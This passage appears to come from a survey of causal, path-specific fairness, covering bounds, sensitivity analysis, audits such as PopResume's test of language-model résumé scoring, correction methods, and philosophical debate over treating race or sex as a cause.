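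These bounds can be wider than necessary. At the bank with two requirements, the 40 percent of Black applicants who have high incomes would all be approved with the most favourable addresses, and none would be with the least favourable. The actual approval rate is 18 percent, so the effect is between −18 and 22 points. The range of 8 to 18 points found earlier is narrower because it also uses the addresses of white applicants. Only the narrower range shows that the effect of redlining exceeds 5 points.

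Both ranges assume that the graph is correct and nothing is hidden. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) allows hidden common causes and several candidate graphs. Its method repeatedly samples models that fit the data and calculates the effect in each. The paper applies this method to COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The indirect effect of sex on the chance of a high score had a 95 percent interval from −6 to 17 points, so even its sign is uncertain.

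For race, they found direct and indirect effects of exactly zero and a spurious effect of 23 to 28 points. The direct and indirect effects are zero because the graph, which they built with a learning algorithm and background knowledge, contains no causal path from race to the score. However, the example graph at the beginning of their paper has an arrow from race to prior criminal records. The intervals also need careful interpretation because they depend partly on how probable the sampling method makes each model before any data are used. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

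Some quantities can only be bounded, even without hidden causes or a recanting witness. For example, the direct effect of 8 points in the original loan model does not tell us how many individuals the bank refuses because of their race, since effects in opposite directions can cancel. Yan and colleagues show that the share of people harmed along a path is not identifiable even in a randomised trial, and that the bounds on it are tighter when they are calculated among similar people and then averaged. Comparing only applicants with the same zip code and income gives a range of 8 to 33 percent for the share of Black applicants whom the bank would refuse as Black people but approve if it treated them as white.

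### Changing the question

Another response to a recanting witness is to estimate a similar effect that can be computed from the data. Recanting-twin effects do this by replacing the unknown income with a random draw from the incomes of the relevant group. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* compared them with the original effects in 320 simulated settings. Across its four scenarios, the two kinds of effect had opposite signs in 5 to 43 percent of cases and ranked the paths differently in 15 to 56 percent.

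In the example of the bank with two requirements, suppose the arrow from race to zip code already carries the change, and we want to know what the path race → income → zip code → loan adds. The true effect is between −10 and 0 points, because a better address cannot help anyone whom the bank refuses for low income. The random-draw version of the effect is +2 points, because it pairs the address that one person's income would buy with another person's income.

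*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) instead measures the effect along the path through one mediator and excludes paths through the recanting witness, as in the sceptic's version of the zip-code effect. It handles hidden common causes by using measured variables as stand-ins. The analyst must find suitable stand-ins and justify further assumptions about how they relate to the hidden causes.

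Grouping variables can also make the direction of an arrow irrelevant. If zip code and income go into one box of mediators, the analyst does not need to know which affects the other. The effect through the whole box is

Σ P(loan | Black, zip, income) × P(zip, income | white) − P(loan | Black)

For the bank with two requirements, this is 54 − 18 = 36 points, whichever way the arrow points. Zhang and Bareinboim take this approach in their standard fairness model, which has one box for mediators and another for common causes of the protected attribute and the decision. The analyst must still know which box each variable belongs in, and the calculation requires that no hidden variable affects both the mediators and the decision. An auditor who needs to separate redlining from the effect of income still has to accept a range of values for the effect, justify the direction of an arrow, or remove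 the doubtful arrows from the decision.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis asks how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Rajamanickam uses the E-value, which for a risk ratio RR is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose a bank refuses Black applicants 1.5 times as often as white applicants with the same recorded finances. The E-value is about 2.4. To explain the whole difference, a hidden variable would have to be associated with both race and refusal by a factor of about 2.4 among applicants with the same recorded finances, or more strongly with one if less strongly with the other. The E-value does not show whether such a variable exists, so someone who knows the lending market has to judge whether one is plausible.

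Other methods recalculate the result for a range of possible hidden causes. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) computes how far a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair could depart from that standard if hidden common causes had distorted its causal model. The method assumes that unobserved influences enter each variable as added noise. Kareem and Çeliktaş added a hidden cause of increasing strength to their simulation of direct discrimination. At the greatest strength they tried, the lower bound of the confidence interval for the share of affected decisions was still about 21 percent, above their threshold of 5 percent.

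Real audits may be less robust than this simulation. Fawkes and colleagues tested how sensitive common statistical measures of fairness are to selection bias and two other kinds of bias. They found that realistic levels of bias could make the range of possible values too wide to be informative. Equal approval rates were the most robust measure, while measures that depend on whether predictions came true were the least. They did not test path-specific effects, but these rely on the same kinds of records and also require a correct causal graph.

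## Auditing and correcting algorithms path by path

An auditor testing hiring software can avoid some of the problems of incomplete records by writing the job applications herself. If she sends identical résumés under different names, she can see whether a name matters. But identical résumés remove the links between sex or race and people's education and work history, so she cannot use them to measure effects through qualifications. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) kept those links when they audited language models, the technology behind chatbots. Employers increasingly use these models to screen résumés.

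### Scoring 60,884 résumés

Yu and colleagues began the audit with a 2023 US census survey, which gave the sex, race, age, state and education of nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers aged 18 to 44. They estimated each person's years of experience from a long-running household survey. They drew first names from Social Security records according to sex and age, and surnames from census tables according to race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with invented schools and employers.

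Seven models scored the résumés from 0 to 100 for fit with a job description. Four read the résumés as text, and four read an image of the page, once with a synthetic photograph of the applicant and once without. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was in both groups. Testing four models on each combination of five occupations, three formats and two protected attributes gave 120 test cases.

Yu and colleagues treat name and state as redlining attributes, and education and experience as justified qualifications. They average over the two orders in which these groups of mediators can change, so the effects through them and the direct effect add up to the total effect. In GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers, the total effect of being male was −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, because opposing effects nearly cancelled. Men's qualifications raised their scores by 1.6 points, while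 the path through names and states lowered them by 0.8 and the direct path lowered them by 0.9.

The paper picks out five patterns. A case can fit more than one of them, or none.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé does not state the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through names and states only | 6 of 120 |
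| Effects through both groups of mediators | 53 of 120 |

"Only" is too strong for the third and fourth rows, because the paper counts an effect as absent whenever its 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. In the third row, for example, when Llama 3.1 scored teachers, men gained 0.8 points through qualifications. The interval for names and states ran from −0.6 to 0.7, so an effect almost as large could have gone unnoticed. Most of the measured effects are below 3 points out of 100, but a small difference can matter if an employer interviews only the top scorers.

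The models date from 2023 to 2025, and developers have since replaced them with newer ones that may behave differently. The profiles also describe only people who already work in each occupation, so they omit anyone employers had kept out of it.

### A direct effect of something the model never saw

The 49 direct effects are puzzling because these résumés had no photograph and did not mention sex or race. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the attribute from other features, such as names or education, and used it in the score. A model may well do that, but the effect would then be indirect, *through* those features. The rules for writing résumés use only the recorded attributes and some random details, so two applicants who match on every attribute except sex would get the same kind of résumé. The true direct effect should therefore be zero.

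The most likely explanation is that the analysis did not hold names fixed. To make the calculation stable, Yu and colleagues sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral ones, using a 75 percent cut-off, and then by the age group that typically has them. They also grouped surnames into four categories, states into four regions and education into three levels. The analysis used these categories, although the models received the actual names.

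Suppose the female-typical category contains two names. One belongs to 900 women and no men, the other to 80 women and 20 men. A model gives résumés with the first name 70 points and résumés with the second name 75, regardless of the applicant's sex. The men in this category average 75 points and the women 70.4. An analyst who compares men and women within the category will find a direct effect of 4.6 points, although the model used only the names.

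Few men have female-typical names, so the comparison also depends on a small number of unusual résumés. When names almost determine sex, it is hard to divide an effect between the two, and errors tend to push the estimates in opposite directions. Some of the results fit this pattern. For accountants, Gemini's direct effect was 5.3 points in men's favour, while its effect through names and states was 6.2 points against them. Llama's effects were 3.4 points in men's favour and 3.0 against. I trust the sum of each pair, about −1.0 for Gemini and 0.3 for Llama, more than either effect alone.

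Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data*, report a similar oddity. They trained models to predict four diseases from patients' records. For lupus, the estimated direct effect of sex was 8.9 percentage points in a model that did not receive the patient's sex and 3.8 points in one that did. Their analysis used only some of the features in the records, so any influence of the omitted features could appear as a direct effect.

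One could check PopResume's figures by using finer categories, or by running the analysis on an artificial scorer that responds only to names and seeing whether the analysis detects a direct effect. Yu and colleagues suggest tests with known biases like this one, but leave them for future work.

The direct effects are easier to believe for résumés with photographs, because a photograph shows a person's sex and is not among the measured mediators. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was in InternVL2's scoring of construction labourers, where the advantage for men rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points. The image generator may also have varied hairstyles or glasses, so part of the direct effect could come from these differences in appearance.

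The audit may understate how much race would affect the scores of real résumés, because first names in PopResume depend on sex and age but not on race. Distinctively Black first names, which the classic résumé experiments relied on, are no more common among Black applicants than among others, so only surnames and states can indicate an applicant's race.

### Oxygen readings and mortgages

Path-specific effects can also be used to audit people's decisions. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen without a blood sample, tend to read too high for patients with dark skin, so a dangerously low level can look safe. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied whether this error affected doctors' use of invasive ventilation. (This is Kevin Zhang, not the Lu Zhang of the redlining definition.) Their data covered 37,222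 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the United States and 4,897 from a hospital in Boston.

The researchers separated the oxygen measurements from everything else doctors measured after admission, such as laboratory results and temperature. They then compared the treatment of patients as Black people with the treatment they would have received if only their oxygen measurements had been those of white patients whose condition was otherwise the same. The path through oxygen made ventilation slightly less frequent for Black patients, by 0.2 percentage points in the national data and 0.5 points in Boston. It lengthened ventilation by 2.3 and 7.4 hours, respectively. Ignoring the other measurements could exaggerate the effect on frequency or even reverse its sign, which is a good reason to separate the mediators.

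These effects include real differences in patients' oxygen levels as well as the oximeter's error, because the oxygen measurements include the more accurate result of an arterial blood test. The effects also cannot be identified if something unrecorded affects both the oxygen measurements and the other measurements, as an undiagnosed lung condition could easily do in intensive care. The narrow confidence intervals (6.9 to 7.9 hours in Boston) do not account for this.

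A recent mortgage audit has more serious problems. Rajamanickam analysed 89,465 applications made in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0 percent of Black applicants and 9.5 percent of white ones. After adjusting for neighbourhood, he estimates that race has a total effect of 7.9 percentage points on the refusal rate. Of this, 6.1 points run through debt, income, credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. He estimates the direct effect at 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.6.

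The public data do not include credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate for approved loans and from the lender's stated reason for refused ones. A score inferred from the reason for refusal will help to explain the refusal, even if that reason was a pretext. The analysis could therefore attribute part of a direct effect to the path through credit scores.

He also claims that his method tolerates hidden common causes of applicants' finances and the lender's decision. But his proof treats applicants who have a certain level of debt as if someone had assigned it to them, which is wrong if, for example, inherited wealth affects both their debts and the decision. His estimate of the total effect also largely leaves out redlining, because he adjusts for the neighbourhood's income level and minority share as background characteristics, though he acknowledges that they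 may partly be effects of race. The study is better evidence that financial differences account for much of the gap than that direct discrimination accounts for 1.9 points of it.

### Rewriting the records

Once an audit has found an impermissible effect, someone has to remove it. One of the earliest methods, by Zhang and colleagues, changes the historical records before anyone trains a model on them. In the loan model, it would leave everybody's race, zip code and income alone and rewrite the table that gives the probability of approval for each combination. Of all the tables that keep the direct and indirect effects at or below the threshold τ in both directions, it chooses the one that minimises

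Σ (P′(*v*) − P(*v*))²

Here *v* runs over all complete profiles, P is the original probability of a profile and P′ is the new one. Because the effects are linear in the entries of the table and the quantity to minimise is quadratic, this is a quadratic programme, which standard software can solve quickly. The algorithm then generates new records from the corrected table.

Applying this to the loan model, with equal numbers of Black and white applicants and a threshold of 5 points, gives these approval rates:

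| Applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black, flagged zip code, low income | 10% | 13% |
| Black, flagged zip code, high income | 50% | 55% |
| Black, unflagged zip code, low income | 40% | 26% |
| Black, unflagged zip code, high income | 80% | 60% |
| White, flagged zip code, low income | 15% | 4% |
| White, flagged zip code, high income | 55% | 52% |
| White, unflagged zip code, low income | 55% | 55% |
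| White, unflagged zip code, high income | 95% | 95% |

The direct effect falls from 8 to 5 points and the zip-code effect from 15 to 5, so the bank now passes both tests. Yet the approval rate of Black applicants has fallen from 35 to 33 percent, and the gap between the groups has grown from 36 to 37 points. Squaring the differences puts a heavy penalty on changes to large groups. Few Black applicants live in unflagged zip codes, so refusing more of them is the way to make addresses matter less with the smallest penalty. White applicants would now lose 25 points if the bank treated them as Black, up from 13, but the tests count only gains.

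The result therefore depends on what we minimise. If we instead minimise the average squared change per applicant under the same limits, the Black approval rate rises slightly to 36 percent and the gap shrinks to 34.5 points.

On real data, the method reduced the effects about as far as the threshold required. In the Adult data, the indirect effect of sex on having a high income fell from 17.5 to 4.9 points and the direct effect from 2.5 to 1.3. In the Dutch census, the direct effect on occupation fell from 22 to 5 points, while the indirect effect stayed at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on corrected Adult data and examined their predictions for other people. They compared their method with three earlier ones. Disparate impact removal alters the other attributes until they no longer predict sex, local massaging changes some of the recorded outcomes, and local preferential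 sampling changes how often records appear in the data. The results for one type of classifier, a support vector machine, were:

| Method | Direct effect (points) | Indirect effect (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.3 | 4.1 | 80.5% |
| Disparate impact removal | 0.5 | 16.7 | 81.5% |
| Local massaging | −12.4 | 27.1 | 76.8% |
| Local preferential sampling | −5.1 | 19.2 | 76.6% |

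Only the proposed method kept both effects below 5 points. This is a reasonable result for 2017, but the older methods were not designed to target path-specific effects. The comparison also omits the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original data, so it does not show how much the correction reduced accuracy.

The Adult data record incomes rather than decisions, so changing the data does not raise anyone's pay. If a bank used the corrected model to estimate applicants' incomes, it would overestimate what some women earn. That might be a defensible lending policy, but the bank would need to know that it was no longer predicting income.

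### Correcting the model or the applicant's data

Nabi and Shpitser make three objections to this approach. It works with tables of probabilities, which become unmanageable when there are many variables. When a recanting witness prevents the effect from being computed, the algorithm deletes arrows into the decision until it can compute an effect, which they call "redefining success". New applicants come from the real, unfair world, so a model that is fair in the corrected data may be unfair to them.

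The first two objections seem right to me. The third applies less to Zhang and colleagues' method, which changes only how decisions depend on applicants' characteristics, not how common those characteristics are. New applicants therefore resemble those in the corrected records. The objection matters more for methods that also change the mediators, including some versions of Nabi and Shpitser's own.

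Nabi and Shpitser fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable, but they consider only parameters that keep the estimated discriminatory effect within the chosen limits. If the fitting changes the distribution of a mediator, they ignore a new applicant's recorded value for it and average over its values in the fitted "fair world" instead. A bank that did this with zip codes would also lose any legitimate information in an applicant's address about that individual.

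They tried the method on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, predicting who would reoffend within two years. They allowed race to influence the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. In the unconstrained model, the direct effect of being Black multiplied the odds of being predicted to reoffend by 1.3. Limiting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent, whereas deleting race reduced it to 64.0 percent. This advantage depends on the type of model, because in a linear regression without interactions, requiring a direct effect of zero is the same as deleting race.

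Chiappa and Gillam leave the trained model unchanged and correct each applicant's mediators. Suppose being white adds 10 points to a neighbourhood score, and a Black applicant has a score of 55. If the path through neighbourhood is unfair, the bank enters 65 and treats her as white, but uses her actual income. This preserves the part of her score that distinguishes her from other Black applicants, which averaging would remove. In non-linear models, the bank must first infer her unobserved background, which requires assumptions about individuals that cannot be tested with the data.

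Kilbertus and colleagues cancel the influence of a proxy through the weights of the model. In their linear case, let P be the quality of the neighbourhood and X the value of the applicant's home, with X = βP + N, where N is the part of the value that does not come from the neighbourhood. The bank's score is

R = *a*P + *b*X = (*a* + *bβ*)P + *b*N

Changing the neighbourhood has no effect on the score if *a* = −*bβ*, which leaves R = *b*(X − βP). For example, if each step up in neighbourhood quality adds $20,000 to a home's value and the bank gives 1 point per $10,000, the bank has to subtract 2 points per step. It can then choose *b* to predict repayment as well as possible. This removes the influence of the neighbourhood, but not every influence of race. If appraisers undervalue homes because their owners are Black, N is lower for those owners, which still lowers their scores.

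### Worse by every stated goal

These methods all restrict what a decision-maker can do, and restrictions usually make some outcomes worse. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that a policy satisfying a causal definition of fairness is almost always *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning that everyone with certain common goals would prefer some other policy. Their example is a college with limited places, where the people with a say in admissions value graduation and diversity but may disagree about how much diversity is worth. With a different policy, the college could have had both more graduates and a more diverse student body.

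The argument rests mainly on replacing weaker admits with stronger ones from the same group. Suppose 200 people from one racial group apply. Half have an 80 percent chance of graduating if admitted, and the other half have a 40 percent chance. A college that admits 100 of them by lottery can expect 60 graduates. If it admits the stronger half instead, it can expect 80 graduates with the same racial composition. It can then give up a few of the extra graduates to admit more students from an underrepresented group, and still have more graduates than under the lottery. Any policy that is not dominated must therefore use a cut-off within each group, and causal constraints almost never permit such cut-offs.

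For counterfactual fairness, Nilforoshan and colleagues prove the more extreme result that the college must admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. An applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance of her possible counterparts of another race. Applicants with the highest chance can meet this requirement only if all their possible counterparts have the highest chance too. The same is then true of the counterparts' counterparts, and so on until the argument covers everyone. In the loan model, if address and income would be drawn at random again in the counterfactual, one step is enough, because any white applicant could be the counterpart of any Black applicant.

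This stronger result depends on uncertainty about the counterparts. If the records determined exactly what each applicant's test score would have been, the college could give her and her one counterpart the same chance of admission and still prefer better-qualified pairs. Path-specific fairness is also less demanding when it applies only to group averages.

The general theorem assumes that people agree on how to rank applicants within a racial group, though they may weigh diversity differently, and that applicants' prospects vary continuously. The example also ignores any effect students have on one another. "Almost always" is meant in the technical sense that exceptions exist but are negligible among all possible populations. The theorem doesn't establish how much better the preferred policy is, and in a given case the difference might be small.

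Defenders of causal constraints have at least two replies. One is that the theorem leaves out the reason for having the constraint. A person may think it wrong to reject applicants because their schools could not prepare them for the test, even if rejecting them produces more graduates and more diversity. The theorem does not cover such preferences. The other reply is that the better policy may need a separate cut-off for each racial group, which uses race directly. A college that is not allowed to do this cannot choose that policy.

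I find the first reply stronger in principle, but it does not help people who adopted a causal definition because they wanted to admit more disadvantaged students. The theorem is a serious problem for them, and they would do better to pursue that goal directly.

### The price of each path

Blocking some paths reduces a model's accuracy more than blocking others. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim split the loss of accuracy between paths. They also divide the reduction in disparity by this loss to show, for each path, how much disparity falls per unit of accuracy lost.

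Suppose the probabilities in the loan model are chances of repayment, and a lender tries to predict them. The applicants include equal numbers of Black and white people, and the lender can delete race, zip code or both from its inputs. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities.

| Step | Increase in error | Reduction in the predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
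| Delete race first | 0.003 | 8 points |
| Then delete zip code | 0.039 | 19 points |
| Delete zip code first | 0.022 | 0 points |
| Then delete race | 0.019 | 27 points |

Deleting both race and zip code increases the error by 0.041 and narrows the gap from 36 points to 9, whichever is deleted first. But the effect of each step depends on the order. Deleting race adds little error as long as the model still has zip code, which can partly replace it. Deleting zip code first makes the predictions worse and doesn't help Black applicants as a group, because the model uses race to make up for the missing addresses. A lender that considered zip code on its own would therefore see no reason to remove it.

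Kashyap and colleagues compared several corrections to their disease-prediction models. They measured performance by the probability that a model ranks a patient who develops the disease above one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For heart attacks, one correction removed the estimated direct effect of sex and lowered performance only from 0.812 to 0.809, but the indirect effect through patients' medical records fell only from 15 points to about 11. Reducing it to 3 points required discarding the features that differed most between men and women, which lowered performance to 0.695. For diabetes, the best model with neither a direct nor an indirect effect of race scored 0.689, compared with 0.743 for the best model overall.

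No method was best for all four diseases, and choosing features carefully sometimes worked as well as the causal methods. For schizophrenia, it removed an estimated 12-point direct effect of race with almost no loss of predictive performance. That result is somewhat uncertain, because the estimates of direct effects may have the problem described above for lupus.

The loss of accuracy from making a model fairer is also uncertain, because these studies measure accuracy against recorded diagnoses. Doctors miss heart attacks in women more often than in men. If a model correctly identifies a woman as at risk but her doctor missed the diagnosis, the prediction counts as wrong. Missed diagnoses may therefore explain part of the apparent loss.

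## Whether race or sex can be isolated as a cause

The calculations so far treat race as a variable separate from zip code, income and names, so an analyst can change race and leave the rest alone. Some critics think this rests on a misunderstanding of what race is. In their view, race has no influence by itself, so the 8-point direct effect in the loan model cannot be a measure of that influence.

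Both sides use a 2004 field experiment as a test case. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Some names were common among white people, such as Emily Walsh and Greg Baker, and others among Black people, such as Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, report that résumés with white names received 50 percent more callbacks for interviews, and that a better résumé made more difference when the name was white. The critics agree that this is evidence of discrimination. The two sides disagree about why it is evidence, since the researchers changed the names and not anyone's race.

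### Causes that nobody can change

An older objection comes from statistics, where many statisticians define the effect of a treatment as the difference between what happens to someone who receives it and what would have happened to the same person without it. A patient who takes a pill would still have been the same person without taking it. Paul Holland, known with Donald Rubin for the slogan "No causation without manipulation", argued in 1986 that race does not fit this definition because a person whose race changed would no longer be the same person.

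Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a related problem of timing. Race affects people from birth, so a job applicant's education, work history and way of speaking all come after the "treatment". We cannot suppose that the applicant becomes white at 23 without also supposing that much of her past was different. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how many people would have taken the Washington metro on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated. For that to happen, the election would have had to go differently first.

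The economist James Heckman replied that Holland confuses the practical problem of estimating an effect with the theoretical problem of defining it. Weinberger, whom Mossé and colleagues cite, makes a similar point about smoking. Researchers are not allowed to force people to smoke, but they can estimate the harm by comparing smokers with similar non-smokers. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that practical obstacles are not decisive, but she objects that changing only a person's race would make no sense even if somebody could do it.

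### The modularity problem

Mossé and colleagues set out this newer objection, which they go on to reject, as an argument with three premises:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if she is treated worse than others and her race causes this.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular.
3. Race is socially constructed, so its effects are not modular.

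It would follow that causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

Many people who measure discrimination rely on premise 1, and so do US courts when they ask whether an outcome would have occurred but for someone's sex. Premise 2 requires modularity, which means that an analyst can change a variable without directly changing any other variable in the model, although other variables may then change as effects. Colour and shade fail this requirement. Turning a red object blue also replaces its shade of red with a shade of blue, so a graph with an arrow from colour to shade would be a mistake.

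In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44 percent of the men who applied to its graduate school but only 35 percent of the women. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Pearl's graph of the case has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex to admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) explain in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that an analyst can separate the direct effect of sex from its effect through department only if the arrows stand for separate mechanisms.

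Premise 3 depends on what "socially constructed" means. On a *thin* view, appearance and ancestry determine a person's race, but society determines what follows from it. On a *thick* view, social facts are also part of what makes someone a member of a race. The philosopher Paul Taylor, for example, includes a person's position in conditions associated with appearance and ancestry, such as employment, insurance and housing. Only the thick view leads to the modularity problem, because if having a certain name or living in a certain district is part of being Black, changing either one is itself a change to race.

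Defenders of the thick view say that an address can contribute to a person's race without deciding it, since many other things contribute too. They therefore deny that the view implies people could change race just by moving house. They also point to people who pass as members of another race, and to people whose racial category changes when they move to another country. Defining race by appearance and ancestry is hard to reconcile with some of these cases.

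### Catholics, freckles and diplomas

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain their position with an analogy to religion. A causal graph might have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. If the graph were modular, all Catholics could start attending Saturday services at a Jewish temple without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. They think this is plainly wrong, because Catholicism consists partly of these practices and beliefs. The relation is like that between a water molecule and its atoms, where removing one hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties.

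They think the same is true of sex at Berkeley. Anyone who draws an arrow from sex to department assumes that sex would remain what it is if men were no more likely than women to apply to mathematics. In their view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what being male means in our society, rather than an effect of being male.

This analogy is more convincing for categories than for individuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann admit that a particular Catholic can skip Mass and still be a Catholic. Likewise, a norm that mathematics is for men could be part of the category of sex, but an individual applicant chooses her department years after other people first classified her as female, so her sex could be a cause of her choice. They reply that causal graphs are supposed to describe general relations, and that we study individual cases only to learn about those relations. But an auditor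 who wants to know why a committee rejected certain applicants may not need the graph to hold in a society with different norms.

Kohler-Hausmann applies the constructionist view to résumés. Schools in Black and white neighbourhoods of most large American cities differ in average quality because of segregation and neglect, so an employer may take the same high school diploma to mean different things from a Black applicant and a white one. A researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known white school, but employers might then make other assumptions about how he got in. Identical résumés therefore do not present employers with candidates who differ only in race.

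She still regards the 2004 experiment as evidence of discrimination because applicants with those credentials ought to get the same response, given what race is and how it has shaped their opportunities. A causal effect of appearance would not be enough to show discrimination of this kind. A careful experiment could detect an employer's dislike of freckles, but we would not put that in the same category as racial discrimination. The philosopher Lily Hu gives a similar example in Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020). If employers called back more Katies than Claires, nobody would infer a prejudice against Claires as a group. By itself, the 2004 experiment shows only a preference for Greg over Jamal, and we need to know something about race to interpret that as racial discrimination.

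These examples show that a causal effect is not *sufficient* for discrimination. Premise 1 is only that one is *necessary*, and Kohler-Hausmann's examples do not refute that. In the television sketch that gave her article its title, Eddie Murphy, made up as a white man, gets a free newspaper that he would otherwise have had to pay for. She agrees that he would have had to pay and denies only that this is what makes the shopkeeper's conduct discriminatory.

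### Where race stops and zip code starts

If living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what race is, the path through zip code is not an indirect effect of race. The table shows what this does to the effects in the loan model, for a change from Black to white:

| What counts as part of race | Direct effect | Through zip code | Through income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither zip code nor income | 8 points | 15 points | 8 points |
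| Zip code | 28 points | – | 8 points |
| Zip code and income | 36 points | – | – |

The bank behaves in the same way in all three rows.

Hu argues in Phenomenal World that the line between direct and indirect effects always depends on a prior theory of race. In her example, two researchers agree that race affects wages partly because Black and white workers end up in different segments of the labour market. If only one of them treats labour-market position as a separate variable, they will calculate different direct effects of race. Each added mediator reduces the direct effect, until nothing may be left to call discrimination. Similarly, a researcher who treats police surveillance of public housing as separate from race assumes that a decision to watch those buildings is not a decision about race.

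An analyst can manage part of this problem by listing the mediators in the graph. Zhang and colleagues would still count the effect through zip code as indirect discrimination, so the bank could not hide redlining from an audit by drawing a more detailed graph. But listing mediators cannot settle whether a variable is separate from race.

Hu also doubts that the effects would stay the same if someone actually cut one of the paths. Researchers sometimes estimate how many fewer Black people the police would kill if Black and white people had the same incomes. She asks why race should affect policing in the same way in such a society, or even mean the same thing there. This is a strong objection to using a path-specific effect to forecast social change, but a weaker one to using it to audit a single bank. Changing the address on a loan application while holding the bank's current rule fixed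 does not require a different society, and an auditor with access to the bank's software could do it thousands of times.

In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Hu turns to path-specific effects themselves. Suppose Jamal has a grade average of 3.7 at Pomona High School, which is predominantly Black, and we want to know how an employer would have treated his white counterpart, Greg. She describes three possible Gregs:

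- one with the same grades at the same school;
- one at the same school with an average of 3.9, to allow for the gap between Black and white students there;
- one with an average of 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby, to allow for the national gap.

Hu thinks we cannot determine from causal facts which comparison is fair to Jamal. She is right, but the three Gregs mostly correspond to different choices of path. The first changes only Jamal's race as the employer sees it, the second also changes the path from race to grades, and the third also changes the path through the choice of school. A path-specific definition makes the choice of path explicit. The analyst still has to choose a population, which determines whether to use the gap at one school or the national gap.

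She also suspects that the method is circular. If blocking the "unfair" paths gives results we find unjust, we will relabel the paths until the results are better, so the labels only repeat what we already believed. People may sometimes reason like this, but they can also learn from the paths. The Berkeley figures looked like discrimination by admissions committees until someone separated the applications by department.

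### Perceived race

In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed a way round Holland's objection. They ask what a decision-maker would do if he perceived an applicant's race differently, rather than what would happen if the race itself changed. A researcher can change a perception, for example by changing the name on a résumé. The perception begins at a definite time, so the applicant's education and work history come before it, and the researcher can hold them fixed. On this view, the 2004 experiment measured how employers responded to perceived race.

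Fixing the time of perception also limits which facts a researcher may adjust for. In a case about traffic stops in North Carolina, a government expert analysed records of 20,059 stops to find out whether deputies treated Latino drivers more harshly. The judge wanted the expert to account for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the officer. But drivers may be reacting to how the officer treats them, and if the officer has already noticed their ethnicity, adjusting for their behaviour could hide discrimination.

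The approach leaves out any effects of race on the applicant before the encounter, so most indirect discrimination has to be analyzed with another method. It also makes the applicant's actual race irrelevant. An employer who rejects a white applicant because he thinks she is Black has responded to perceived race, and writers disagree about whether he wrongs her in the same way he would wrong a Black applicant.

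Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceived race is no easier to isolate than race. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an anthropologist shows people a film of a woman who waves a stick and mutters. The audience sees a witch casting a spell if the woman has a pointed hat and warts, and someone talking to herself if she doesn't. The hat and warts change which action the audience sees, rather than just adding the information that the woman is a witch. Similarly, studies have found that names common among Black people make readers think of lower social class and criminal records, and that people are more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing is Black.

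The effect of perceived race "and nothing else" is difficult to measure because assumptions about class may be part of perceiving someone as Black. If they are, researchers who cancel them out remove part of the effect they want to measure. Researchers who treat these assumptions as separate from perceived race have to explain why. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think researchers often decide which assumptions are part of perceived race according to which ones they consider unfair to act on, and then present the result as a purely causal finding.

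Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white people with similar arrest files at similar rates, and concluded that perceived race had little effect. But a prosecutor who expects Black people to have been arrested more often may read a clean record differently when it belongs to a Black defendant. Race might therefore have affected how prosecutors judged the files even though the charging rates were similar.

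Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to replace the separate variables for race and arrest record with a single variable that has one value for each combination, such as "Black person with no prior arrests". This would not change any predictions, because any set of charging rates fits both versions. Likewise, the finding that employers in the 2004 experiment responded less to good résumés with Black names can be described as an interaction between two variables or as the name changing what the résumé meant. The callback data fit both descriptions equally well.

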